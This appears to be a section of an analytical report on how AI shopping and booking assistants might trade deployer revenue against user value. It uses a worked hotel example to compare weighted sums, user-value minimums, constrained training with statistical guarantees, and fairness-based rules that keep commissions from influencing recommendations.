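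Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling influence over the model's internal activity. They identify the artificial neurons that do most to make a model name a particular brand. While the model writes, the system amplifies some of these neurons by doubling their activity, and the advertiser pays according to how many it amplifies. The more neurons it amplified, the more often the model mentioned the brand. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no amplification, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. For a price of 0.372, the system amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer gives more detail and a link. For 0.419, it amplifies 700, and the Red Cross appears much earlier.

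A separate network sets the prices, and Yun and colleagues train it to maximise

revenue + w_user × answer quality

This is a weighted sum, with the weight w_user on the user's side. Raising w_user improved answer quality and reduced revenue in tests with two and with three advertisers. Revenue fell to zero as w_user rose when the answers that attracted clicks were very different from those that scored well on quality, but the deployer kept much of its revenue even at high quality when they were similar.

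However, another language model produces the quality score by rating the answer's relevance and coherence, which leaves a serious gap. A fluent recommendation of hotel C is as relevant and coherent as one of hotel A, so the score could stay the same while the traveller loses 6. Language models may also be poor judges of what people want from advertising. Ai and colleagues asked eight leading models to predict people's choices between two placements, with a tie as a third option, and the best were right only about half the time.

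### When a high bid outweighs the user's loss

Han and Dai's screening rule admits an advertisement when it raises total welfare, as they measure it, so an irrelevant advertisement needs a higher bid but isn't barred. The rule excluded NovaSkin at a bid of 2 but would have admitted it at 3.41 with the same irrelevant text. At a bid of 10, their allocation formula would give NovaSkin the first sentence about 43% of the time.

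The result also depends on f, which Han and Dai chose by hand. If the deployer halved the value it placed on ordinary text, NovaSkin's reserve price would drop to 1.71 and its original bid of 2 would pass. Han and Dai leave learning f from user behavior to future work. Until then, the deployer chooses f, just as it chooses λ in the hotel example.

It also matters whose welfare the total includes. Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's gains, which leaves out users. Their design does protect users in other ways, such as by marking advertisements and keeping the original answer's sentences intact. Han and Dai include the value of ordinary content but have no separate term for the user's loss from a bad purchase.

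Counting users in full wouldn't solve the problem either. If user value and commission are both in dollars, total welfare is the score at λ = 1, and C wins with 12 to A's 11. The usual defence of maximising total welfare is that the gain is large enough for everyone to benefit. The deployer could recommend C and pay the traveller a rebate of 6, which would leave the traveller with 10, as with A, and the deployer with 2 instead of 1. A deployer that paid the rebate would still meet a no-harm guarantee. But neither auction pays users anything, and a traveller doesn't benefit from compensation the deployer could have paid but didn't.

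A weighted sum limits harm to the traveller if commissions are capped. The assistant moves from A to another offer only if the extra revenue, multiplied by λ, is at least as large as the traveller's loss. If no hotel may pay more than 8, the extra revenue over A is at most 7, so the loss is at most 7λ. Setting λ at 3/7 or lower would therefore keep a bounded-harm guarantee with a limit of 3 for every such decision, provided the user values are right. Without a cap there is no such limit, and an open auction is designed to find out how much advertisers will pay.

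### How sellers respond to the weight

Commissions have been fixed so far, but sellers choose them, and they can take the recommender's bias into account. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model two sellers who pay an adviser, such as a broker or a doctor, for each sale. The adviser knows better than the customer which product is likely to suit, and cares about both commission and suitability. Let p be the probability that the first product suits the customer better, c₁ and c₂ the two commissions, and s the value the adviser places on getting the match right. The adviser recommends the first product when

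p ≥ 1/2 − (c₁ − c₂) / 2s

If the first product pays a commission of 4, the second pays 2, and s = 10, the adviser recommends the first product when it has at least a 40% chance of being the better match. With s = 5, a 30% chance is enough. A low s corresponds to a high λ in the hotel assistant's score.

Sellers pay higher commissions when the adviser cares less about suitability, because each extra dollar then changes more recommendations. But if the two sellers have the same costs, they end up paying the same commission, so c₁ − c₂ is zero and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer, however low s is. This is the best theoretical support for a revenue term, since it shows competition can cancel the bias. The bias remains in the hotel example, where C pays eight times as much as A.

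If one seller has lower costs than the other, it pays a higher commission and the advice tilts towards its product. Some tilt raises total welfare, because that product takes fewer resources to supply. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore warn that bans, caps and compulsory disclosure of commissions can lower total welfare. Disclosure reduces both sellers' commissions, but the lower-cost seller's falls by more. In their model, disclosure lowers total welfare when the adviser already cares a lot about suitability, and raises it when the adviser cares little.

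In the model, the welfare gains go to the sellers and the adviser, not to customers. Each seller sets its price equal to the full value the customer expects from the product, given the advice. Better advice therefore raises prices, and on average the customer is no better off than if they had bought nothing.

The model also assumes that customers understand the adviser's incentives. In *How (not) to pay for advice* (2011), Inderst and Ottaviani consider customers who don't. Commissions can serve wary customers by giving the adviser a reason to find out which product suits them. But customers who believe the advice is unbiased are willing to pay too much, and sellers exploit this by charging high prices. Users of assistants may well be this trusting. More than a third of the responses to Xu and colleagues' survey raised trust and objectivity, and one participant wrote that people often fail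 to notice hidden advertisements because they trust AI.

In *A model of biased intermediation*, De Cornière and Taylor (2019) find that whether consumers can gain from bias depends on whether a seller's interests and its customers' interests are congruent or in conflict. They are congruent when what makes a customer more valuable to the seller also makes the product better for the customer. This is plausibly true of a free website that earns more from each visit when its content is better. If a search engine favours that site, its owner expects more visitors and has more reason to invest in content. Consumers can then end up better off than with an unbiased search engine.

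With conflict, the seller gains at the customer's expense, most obviously by raising its price. Bias then harms consumers because the favoured seller offers a worse deal. Hotels that set their own prices fit this case. Suppose the commission stays the same. At λ = 1, C leads both A and B by 1 point, so C's owners could raise the price by almost 1 and still get the recommendation. At λ = 2, C leads its closest rival, B, by 5, so they could raise it by almost 5. The traveller's loss would then be much greater than the 6 calculated from the original offers.

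Being able to ignore an assistant that gives bad advice protects users less than one might hope. *Optimal Recommender System Design* (Lee, 2021) gives the example of a shopper looking for bug spray on Amazon. The shopper thinks each of the two sprays is unlikely to work and would buy neither without advice. If Amazon sold its sponsored slot to the highest bidder regardless of fit, the slot would carry no information about which spray works, so the shopper would ignore it and sellers would stop paying for it. Amazon therefore does better by giving a discount on the slot to the seller whose spray suits the shopper.

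Lee shows that revenue is highest when the discount is just large enough to persuade the shopper to buy. At that point, the shopper gains nothing on average from following the recommendation. In this example, a good match benefits the shopper as much as a bad match harms them, so half of the recommended sprays would be bad matches. Being free not to buy protects the shopper only from ending up worse off than with no recommender.

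Lee also compares a platform that maximises revenue with one that maximises total welfare, assuming shoppers would always rather buy something than nothing. The welfare-maximising platform recommends well-matched products more often, which benefits consumers but reduces the joint profit of the platform and its sellers. So giving user value its full weight is better for users than ignoring it, but Lee doesn't consider a platform that gives revenue no weight.

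## The case for a guaranteed minimum of user value

Under a weighted sum, a large enough commission can outweigh any loss to the traveller. A deployer can prevent this by setting a user-value minimum and earning as much as it can while meeting it. If every recommendation must be worth at least 7 to the traveller, the hotel assistant recommends B. It still recommends B if C's commission rises from 8 to 14, or even to 100, because C is worth only 4 to the traveller.

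Users can also learn more from a minimum than from a weight. If a deployer promises "We never recommend an offer worth less than 7" and explains how it measures value, a traveller knows the least that a recommended offer will be worth. A traveller can't work this out from a weight of 0.8, because the result also depends on the commissions. Companies themselves find it hard to choose weights that match what they want, which is partly why Cai and colleagues preferred a constraint for Kuaishou's video ranking.

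### Maximising revenue within a limit

Researchers often write this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has four parts: the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward for each action. For the hotel assistant, a state could be the traveller's history and the rooms still free, and the reward is the commission. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit on the total cost. In the notation of Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, the aim is to find the policy π that solves

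maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ α

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and α is the limit. Suppose the cost is the user value lost compared with A, and the limit is an average of 3 per traveller. The deployer is then maximising R subject to U ≥ 7.

With three offers, anyone can list the possible policies and strike out those that break the limit. Nobody can do that for a language model or a catalogue of millions of products, so training usually replaces the limit with a price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier μ, and the policy learns to maximise

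R + μ(U − 7)

The training procedure then corrects μ in a loop:

1. Improve the policy at the current μ.
2. Measure the breach, 7 − U, on the improved policy's recommendations.
3. Raise μ in proportion to the breach. If U is above 7, lower μ instead, but never below zero.
4. Repeat.

Zhang and colleagues used this loop for a recommender that takes comments in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks for ankle boots and the system later shows something else. A second model learned from examples, rather than from a written formula, to recognise recommendations that contradicted an earlier comment, and its output served as the measure of violation. The policy changed fastest and the multiplier slowest, which gives the policy time to adapt to each value of the multiplier before the next. Zhang and colleagues also capped the multiplier, which keeps training stable but brings back the weakness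 of a weighted sum, because a large enough reward can outweigh a violation.

Here is the loop for the hotel assistant, starting at μ = 0 and changing μ by a tenth of the breach each time:

| Round | μ | Score of A (1 + 3μ) | Score of B | Score of C (8 − 3μ) | Recommended | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 8.0 | C | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4 | 7.1 | C | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 4 | 6.2 | C | 4 |
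| 4 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4 | 5.3 | C | 4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.4 | A | 10 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 4 | 5.3 | C | 4 |

From round 4 on, the assistant alternates between C and A. The two tie at μ = 7/6, about 1.17, and every traveller gets C when μ is below that and A when it is above. This matches the tie at λ = 6/7 in the weighted sum, since μ is the weight on user value relative to revenue and λ is the weight on revenue relative to user value. Smaller steps keep μ closer to 7/6 but don't stop the switching. A real model's behaviour shifts gradually from one update to the next, so it may swing less sharply, but the updates still push it towards C and A in turn.

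The swings matter because training has to stop at some round. A deployer that stops after round 6 releases an assistant that gives every traveller an offer worth 4, even if user value averaged over a long run of rounds was 7. The deployer needs to check the final policy separately, or release a mixture of the policies from many rounds.

The loop has one clear advantage over a fixed weight. If C's commission rises to 14, the tie moves to μ = 13/6, and further training raises μ to match. Without further training, the assistant would keep using μ = 7/6 and send everyone to C as soon as the commission rose.

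### Half the travellers at 4

Splitting travellers evenly between A and C meets an average minimum of 7 and earns an average commission of 4.5. Recommending B to everyone also gives an average of 7 but earns only 4. A deployer that maximises revenue subject to an average minimum will therefore choose the even split, which earns more by giving half of its users the worst offer on the list.

Travellers also get no more than the minimum, because maximising revenue trades any user value above 7 for commission. This becomes worse as the product improves. Suppose better search raises the value of A from 10 to 13 and the minimum stays at 7. The assistant can now meet the minimum by recommending A to one traveller in three and C to the other two. Average user value is still 7, while the average commission rises from 4.5 to about 5.7, so the deployer gets the whole benefit of the better search. A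 minimum set relative to the baseline avoids this. With a permitted loss of 3, it would rise to 10 along with the value of A. Whoever sets the minimum, usually the deployer, also decides whether it ever rises.

A deployer can also guarantee a minimum for its own revenue instead of for user value. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) describes a feed that maximises clicks while keeping revenue above a set level. With the current hotel offers, a revenue minimum of 4.5 leads to the same half-and-half policy as a user-value minimum of 7. If commissions drop, the side without a guarantee bears the loss. For example, if C's commission fell from 8 to 7, a deployer bound by the user-value minimum could earn only 4, and travellers would still average 7. Under the revenue minimum, the deployer would still earn 4.5, but travellers' average would drop to 6.5.

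### Limits on each recommendation

A minimum user value for each recommendation rules out C before revenue is considered. Everyone gets B, and the deployer earns 4 per booking instead of 4.5. Giving up that 0.5 spares half of the travellers the worst offer.

Such a limit doesn't need a multiplier if the system can check each option before showing it. Zhang and colleagues' system discarded any item that the second model rated as likely to contradict an earlier comment, then drew another. An assistant's deployer could likewise score finished drafts and discard those below the minimum.

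A fixed minimum can be impossible to meet for some requests. On a festival weekend, the best available room might be worth 5 to the user, so a minimum of 7 would leave the assistant with nothing to recommend. A minimum set relative to the baseline avoids this problem because the baseline's own choice always meets it. This form guarantees a bound on the harm from each decision and is the most useful version of the minimum, although it depends on user values that the deployer can only estimate.

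A stricter rule ranks offers by user value and uses revenue only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. A beats B and C whatever commissions they pay. Offer D, which is also worth 10 to the user but pays a commission of 3, beats A. If the user values are right, every traveller gets the best available offer, so the rule guarantees no harm in each decision.

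But exact ties almost never occur when a model estimates user value to several decimal places. An offer scored at 10.00 would beat one at 9.99 that paid ten times the commission, although no measurement of user value is that precise. A sensible deployer would treat offers within some tolerance of the best one as tied. With a tolerance of 0.1, a traveller could lose at most 0.1 of user value per booking to the deployer's revenue interest. With a tolerance of 3, the assistant recommends B, as it does under the bounded-harm limit. So a strict ordering and a per-decision limit are the same rule with different permitted losses.

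If user values are whole numbers and commissions are capped, a small enough weight can produce the same ranking as the strict ordering. At λ = 0.1, C's owners would have to pay more than 61 for C to beat A, while under the strict ordering no payment would be enough.

### Three systems in use

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, mixes advertisements with recommended products. E-commerce sites had traditionally put a fixed number of advertisements in fixed positions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adaptive Display Exposure for Real-Time Advertising*, let the number vary under two limits. Advertisements could make up at most a set share of the items shown over a day, for example 35%, and at most a larger share of those on any one page, for example 50%. In simulations based on Taobao's logs, the system took 15 candidate advertisements and 15 recommended products, multiplied each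 advertisement's score by a learned factor, sorted all 30 together and showed the top ten. A second policy chose a target for each hour so the site could show more advertisements when they were worth more.

The daily limit applies to the average across pages, while the page limit applies to each decision. Wang and colleagues wanted to show more advertisements to people who tend to click on them. With only the daily limit, the site could have filled 35% of its pages entirely with advertisements and shown none on the rest. With the page limit, it must spread the same number over at least 70% of pages.

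In the simulations, the daily share slightly exceeded the limit at all three settings: 35.8% against 35%, 41.4% against 41%, and 46.7% against 46%. In a live test, Wang and colleagues found that the system met the overall limit. It raised revenue per thousand impressions by 9%, the click-through rate by 3% and sales by 2%, compared with showing everyone a fixed number of advertisements.

These limits protect shoppers from too many advertisements but not from bad ones, because a misleading advertisement counts the same toward the limit as a useful one. Even the protection against quantity was weak, because training penalized the policy as much for falling below the target share of advertisements as for exceeding it by the same amount, so the target acted as a quota rather than a maximum. The higher click and sales figures suggest that shoppers weren't put off, but they don't measure whether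 people were pleased with what they bought. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (2022) keeps limits at both levels, including on how densely advertisements may appear within a request, and again balances revenue against engagement.

Kuaishou's system put its limits on users' responses instead. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried to maximise watch time while keeping each of several other responses, such as likes, shares and comments, above a minimum. Adjusting several multipliers at once was slow, and the far more frequent watch-time data obscured the rare responses. In the public data set they used, users liked 1.6% of the videos they saw and commented on 0.24%. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy to maximise each of the rarer responses, then trained the main policy on watch time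 with a fixed penalty for departing from those policies. This second stage doesn't check whether each response stays above its minimum.

In the live test, the two-stage method raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733% compared with the platform's existing model. Comments fell by 0.619%, less than the 1% change the researchers treat as significant. A simpler method, which added interactions to watch time with a single weight, raised watch time by 0.309% and reduced comments by 1.313%. The two-stage method then went into full use.

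But every quantity in the problem is a kind of engagement, so the constraint protects some kinds of engagement from another. In an earlier preprint, the researchers argued that companies compete for people's attention, whereas shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly". The public data also recorded a "hate" response, which is probably the closest it had to a complaint. In an offline comparison with a model that imitated the existing recommendations, a method that looks for Pareto-optimal policies reduced "hate" responses by 57% but also reduced watch time by 7.4%. The two-stage method reduced "hate" responses by 19% and raised watch time by 2.2%. Cai and colleagues ruled out the Pareto method because it didn't prioritize watch time. A deployer trying to guarantee user value would at least have had to ask how much the lost watch time was worth to viewers.

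LinkedIn ranks the ordinary posts in a member's feed with one system and the advertisements with another, then merges the two lists in a quick final step. In *Ads Allocation in Feed via Constrained Optimization*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2020) treated this merging as a constrained problem that sets revenue against engagement. They tested several algorithms in simulations and A/B tests, and by publication the best one was handling all of LinkedIn's feed traffic. In *Learning List-wise Representation in Reinforcement Learning for Ads Allocation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method as giving posts and advertisements a unified ranking score in which the gap between neighbouring advertisements is an important factor.

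*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that varied that gap. LinkedIn's normal setting was a minimum gap of 6, and test groups of about a million members each had gaps from 3 to 9 for around three months. More advertisements increased revenue and reduced interaction with the feed. The preprint has since been withdrawn, so its results deserve less weight. LinkedIn's constraint also concerns engagement, and engagement data don't show whether a member stopped commenting because the feed became tiresome or because they found a job.

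Not every company uses a limit. At Meituan, a Chinese food delivery platform, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a system on the sum of advertising revenue, service fees and a weighted score for user experience. The score is 2 if the user places an order, 1 if they click and 0 if they leave. This sum sets no minimum for user experience, and it counts an order as a good experience before the food has arrived.

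### How much does a limit on advertisements protect users?

An extra advertisement harms users more in some searches than in others. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect in an Android app store with about 40 million monthly users. For 66 days, more than five million people saw between one and six advertisements above the ordinary search results. Showing six advertisements instead of one raised revenue per user by 43% and reduced the number of apps people installed from search by up to 5%. People also searched up to 3% more, perhaps because they were having trouble finding what they wanted.

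Extra advertisements reduced installs both for queries whose advertisements usually led to many installs and for those whose advertisements led to few. Revenue rose sharply for the first group, but in the second the extra advertisements harmed users and earned the company nothing. A uniform limit on the number of advertisements permits this waste. A limit on lost installs would come closer to a user-value minimum, although installs are only a proxy for user value.

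The system that Rashid and Yoganarasimhan later deployed uses a weighted score and guarantees no minimum. It chooses the number of advertisements for each query based on recent results. It earned about as much as always showing five, with about 3% more installs. The system keeps 10% of users on fixed numbers of advertisements, including a group that still sees only one. The company can compare everyone else's installs with that group's in the same weeks, even as apps and advertisers change. It could then test a promise that users lose at most 2% of their installs, at least on average.

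### Constraints on language models

Dai and colleagues applied the constrained approach to assistants in 2023 with a method called Safe RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is training with a reward model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) that ordinary RLHF generally trains one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, or combines two scores by rule of thumb. In Safe RLHF, annotators judge which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements are used to train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements a cost model. Training then maximises the average reward while holding the average cost at or below zero, and a further limit keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its starting point.

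The same structure would fit a revenue term, with commission as the reward and the user's loss as the cost. Averaging would also cause the same problem, because many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit. To get a guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues used Seldonian algorithms, a class of methods that Thomas and colleagues defined in 2019. The person running such an algorithm sets a limit and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must have at most a δ probability of returning a model that breaks the limit, and it may return no model at all.

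Chittepu and colleagues' version first splits the available prompts into two sets. It trains a model on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a margin to the average cost. The margin grows with the spread of the costs. The algorithm then has the model answer the prompts in the second set, which played no part in training, and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

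upper bound = average cost + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test prompts, and t depends on δ (about 1.65 for δ = 5% and a large test set). The algorithm returns the model only if the upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the deployer can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the hotel deployer wants to be 95% confident that travellers lose at most 3 on average. Its new assistant recommends C to 47% of them and A to the rest, so the average loss is about 2.8 and the standard deviation is about 3. With 400 test travellers, the upper bound on the average loss is 2.8 + 1.65 × 3/20, or 3.05, and the assistant fails. With 1,600, the bound is 2.92, and the assistant passes. More test data lets the deployer pass with an average loss closer to the limit, but the assistant still gives almost half of all travellers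 the worst offer.

The language-model experiments concerned harmful content, not revenue. Chittepu and colleagues ran their method 30 times on a small model with δ set at 10%, and every model it returned was safe by the cost model's standard. Thirty successes are just enough to rule out a failure rate above about 10%, and the runs resampled the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Another test used five progressively tighter limits, with a single run at each setting. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two tightest. In a comparison of answers to 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. It judged the new method's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29.

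The guarantee covers only the average cost, so individual answers could still exceed the threshold. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model classed 97% to 99% of the new models' answers as safe and the remaining 1% to 3% as harmful. That rate may be tolerable for rude remarks, but an assistant that handles millions of bookings could harm tens of thousands of people.

### What the proofs assume

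The proof requires the test cases to be independent draws from the same population. Holding back the second set of prompts achieves this for one model, but not if the deployer keeps training and testing new models. Suppose a deployer trains twenty models that all break the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test on fresh data. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A deployer that picks its release from many candidates therefore has to count every attempt or set δ much lower for each.

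The formula also assumes that the average of the losses in the test follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is usually close to the truth when there are many test cases, but it can be badly wrong when harm is rare and severe. If one traveller in 10,000 books a fraudulent listing and loses 50,000 on the hotel scale, while nobody else loses anything, the average loss is 5, well over the limit of 3. A test on 1,600 travellers would include no such case 85% of the time, and the formula would then give an upper bound of zero.

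Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption, requiring only that every loss lies within a known range. With 1,600 travellers and losses from 0 to 6, the hotel assistant's upper bound is 2.98, only slightly higher than before. When losses can reach 50,000, the bound is above 1,500 and the assistant fails. It should fail, but with losses that large, even a harmless assistant would pass only if the deployer tested it on an enormous number of travellers.

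Both the training constraint and the final test rely on the learned cost model, so if that model measures harm incorrectly, the proof guarantees the wrong quantity. The method also scores each answer separately, so the test would miss harm that builds up over months of conversation, such as a gradual change in what the traveller wants.

Finally, the guarantee requires the prompts after release to come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since harmful requests can become more common and people can reword them to avoid detection. With a revenue term, sellers also have a financial reason to change the conditions. If the hotel assistant passes its test in May, C's owners can raise their price in June, and a room that was worth 4 to the traveller may then be worth 2. Retesting on recent bookings would reveal the change,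 but only after some travellers had booked at the higher price.

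## The case for decisions that ignore revenue

Hotels have a reason to pay higher commissions if doing so can win them more recommendations. A deployer can remove that reason by promising that its earnings won't affect what the assistant recommends. This promise is the no-influence guarantee, and many of the methods for keeping it come from research on fairness in machine learning.

Fairness researchers start by naming a protected attribute, such as race or sex, that must not affect a decision. For the hotel assistant, the protected attribute is what each hotel pays the deployer. Price, location and reviews are unprotected, because travellers care about them.

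In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) divide the attributes of Amazon's products in a similar way. They treat Amazon's ownership of an offer as protected because the European Union's Digital Markets Act bans dominant platforms from favouring their own offers. Shoppers seem to agree, since 86% of 300 British shoppers said price influenced their purchases and only 9% said the seller's identity did. After accounting for unprotected attributes such as price, quality and delivery, the researchers found almost no favouritism in Amazon's unpaid search results in Germany, France and the UK. When Amazon and other sellers offered the same product, Amazon had a 4.9% advantage in one of eight samples. Its own-brand products were 46% to 50% less visible than comparable ones. But the researchers left out sponsored listings, where sellers pay for position.

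### Hiding the commission

The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness. As Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it, an algorithm is fair if it doesn't explicitly use the protected attribute. For the hotel assistant, that means

recommendation = f(request, price, location, reviews)

with no commission among the inputs. The deployer could achieve this by deleting one column from a table.

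Suppose the deployer deletes the commissions from the model's input but still trains the model to maximise u + r. If every hotel pays a commission of 5% of its price, then A, B and C cost 20, 80 and 160. The model can learn to infer each commission from the price, and it still recommends C. The deployer can't delete the prices too, because the traveller needs an assistant that takes price into account.

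As with the rule that always recommends C, a test that changed C's commission after training would not detect the commission's influence, because the model has no access to the commission. The deployer can detect the influence only by retraining the model with different commissions. So hiding the commission from the model does little unless the deployer also removes it from the training reward.

Other inputs can reveal commissions. For example, hotels that pay more than 5 might get a "partner" badge that the model sees. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar case, in which a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school helps to predict grades, so the best predictor responds to race without seeing it. Withholding the name of the school removes this incentive, and removing the badge would likewise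 remove the hotel assistant's incentive to respond to commissions.

A developer sometimes needs to use the protected attribute to remove its effects. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. If the insurer puts both race and colour into a simple linear model, the overcharge disappears, because the model can separate the two reasons for owning a red car. Similarly, a deployer may need its commission records to separate a hotel's appeal from the effects of what the hotel paid.

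Payments can also affect the information an assistant uses to write its answer. Qiu and Mei describe assistants that first retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. If payments affect which documents the system retrieves, the model can recommend C because most of those documents are about C, even if it has no information about commissions. Payments that affect which booking site the assistant searches can have the same result.

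### The same answer at any commission

Counterfactual fairness is a stricter definition. A decision about a person meets it if the decision would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Applied to commissions, the condition is

P(x | do(r), traveller, offers) = P(x | do(r′), traveller, offers)

for every offer x and any two lists of commissions r and r′. Each side is the probability that the assistant recommends x when someone sets the commissions to the values in that list.

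Here are three scoring rules under four lists of commissions for A, B and C:

| Rule | 1, 4, 8 | 8, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | A | A | A |
| u + 0.5r | A | A | A | C |
| u + r | C | A | A | C |

Only the first rule gives the same answer every time. The second rule would pass a test that used only the first three lists, so a deployer has to test with commissions well above the current ones.

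A counterfactual comparison is hard to define for race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what else about the person would be different in them. The comparison is easier to define for a hotel's commission, because the commission is a number in a contract that the deployer can change without changing the hotel.

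Commissions can also affect prices, however. If C's owners raise their commission by 6 and add 6 to the price of the room, the assistant should be able to respond to the new price, but changing only the deployer's share of that price should make no difference. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Here the commission is the protected attribute, so the simplest way to use this result is to ignore prices, which would be absurd for a traveller. They note that some versions of the definition allow the attribute to have an effect along chosen paths, and a sensible version for commissions would allow an effect through the price the traveller pays.

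### Equal visibility for equally good offers

On a page of results, a hotel's position matters as well as whether it appears at all. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define an item's exposure as

exposure of i = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts item i in position j, and vⱼ is the share of users who look at that position. In their examples vⱼ is proportional to 1/log(1 + j). If everyone looks at the first position, 63% look at the second and 50% at the third.

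Suppose A's owners stop paying commission, while D, which is also worth 10 to the traveller, still pays 3. If the deployer always puts D first and A second, D's exposure is 1 and A's is 0.63. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, measures unfairness as the difference between the two exposures, and here that difference is 0.37. If the deployer alternates them, both have an exposure of about 0.82, and the difference is zero.

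The traveller gets a hotel worth 10 either way, so equal exposure mainly protects A's owners. Travellers benefit indirectly, because hotels that can't buy the first position have less reason to raise their prices to cover its cost.

For offers of unequal quality, researchers often require exposure to be proportional to merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) states the rule as

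exposure of i / merit of i = exposure of j / merit of j

The rule cannot be satisfied for A, B and C when merit is measured by user value. The three positions have a total exposure of 2.13. A's share would be 1.01, but the highest exposure available is 1, in the first position. C's share would be 0.41, but the lowest available is 0.5, in the last position.

*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) finds such constraints infeasible for many queries and relaxes them so that a worse item may get more than its share, but a better one may not. Under this rule, the hotel site could put A first only about 89% of the time. The remaining travellers would see B first, even with no commission involved. That may be fair to B's owners, but A is better for those travellers. A deployer that only wants to neutralise commissions should rank by user value and equalise exposure among offers that are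 equally good.

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) shows that equal exposure can also leave sellers with unequal results. Suppose A and D each come first half the time, but D comes first for people ready to book and A for people just browsing. D then gets most of the bookings despite the equal exposure. A deployer could therefore meet the constraint and still favour the hotel that pays.

### Adding the constraint to training

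When the deployer already has an estimate of each offer's value, it can choose the probabilities Pᵢⱼ with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a total subject to limits. The program maximises the expected user value of the page, subject to equal exposure and the rule that each offer fills one position and each position holds one offer. The system converts the resulting table of probabilities into a mixture of ordinary rankings and draws one ranking for each visitor.

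Singh and Joachims try this on six job applicants, three men and three women, whose relevance to an employer falls in even steps from 0.81 to 0.76. Ranking them by relevance puts the men in the top three places and gives them about 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women. Giving both groups equal average exposure lowers a standard measure of ranking quality from 3.819 to 3.803, a drop of less than half a percent.

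The constraint makes the results only slightly less useful because the applicants are almost equally good. If one group had a relevance of around 0.8 and the other of around 0.02, the same constraint would make roughly every second result useless. Similarly, a rule that gave paying and non-paying hotels equal average exposure would harm users if one group was much worse, but not if the two were equally good.

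A model that learns to rank from data can include the constraint as a penalty. Yadav, Du and Joachims (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions*, maximise

user value − μD²

where D measures how far the exposure of two groups departs from their merit. For paying and non-paying hotels,

D = (merit of non-paying × exposure of paying) − (merit of paying × exposure of non-paying)

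When D's hotel always comes first and A, which pays nothing, comes second, the measure is 10 × 1 − 10 × 0.63, or 3.7. When the two hotels alternate, it is zero. Yadav and colleagues train one model for each of several values of μ, then keep the most useful one that meets the limit.

A language model's answer is prose, so there may be no list of positions to equalise. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of the person described. For pairs in which the difference shouldn't matter, one of their methods adds the penalty

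½(m − m′)²

where m and m′ are the average scores that a reward model gives to the answers to the two prompts. A hotel deployer could use pairs that differ only in which hotel has the partner badge. Because the penalty compares scores, it doesn't punish harmless differences in wording.

The reward model was also biased, giving identical answers different scores depending on the person described in the prompt. The researchers' best method therefore scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, after changing words such as "she" to "he" where necessary. A deployer would need the same precaution if its reward model had learned to give higher scores to answers about partner hotels.

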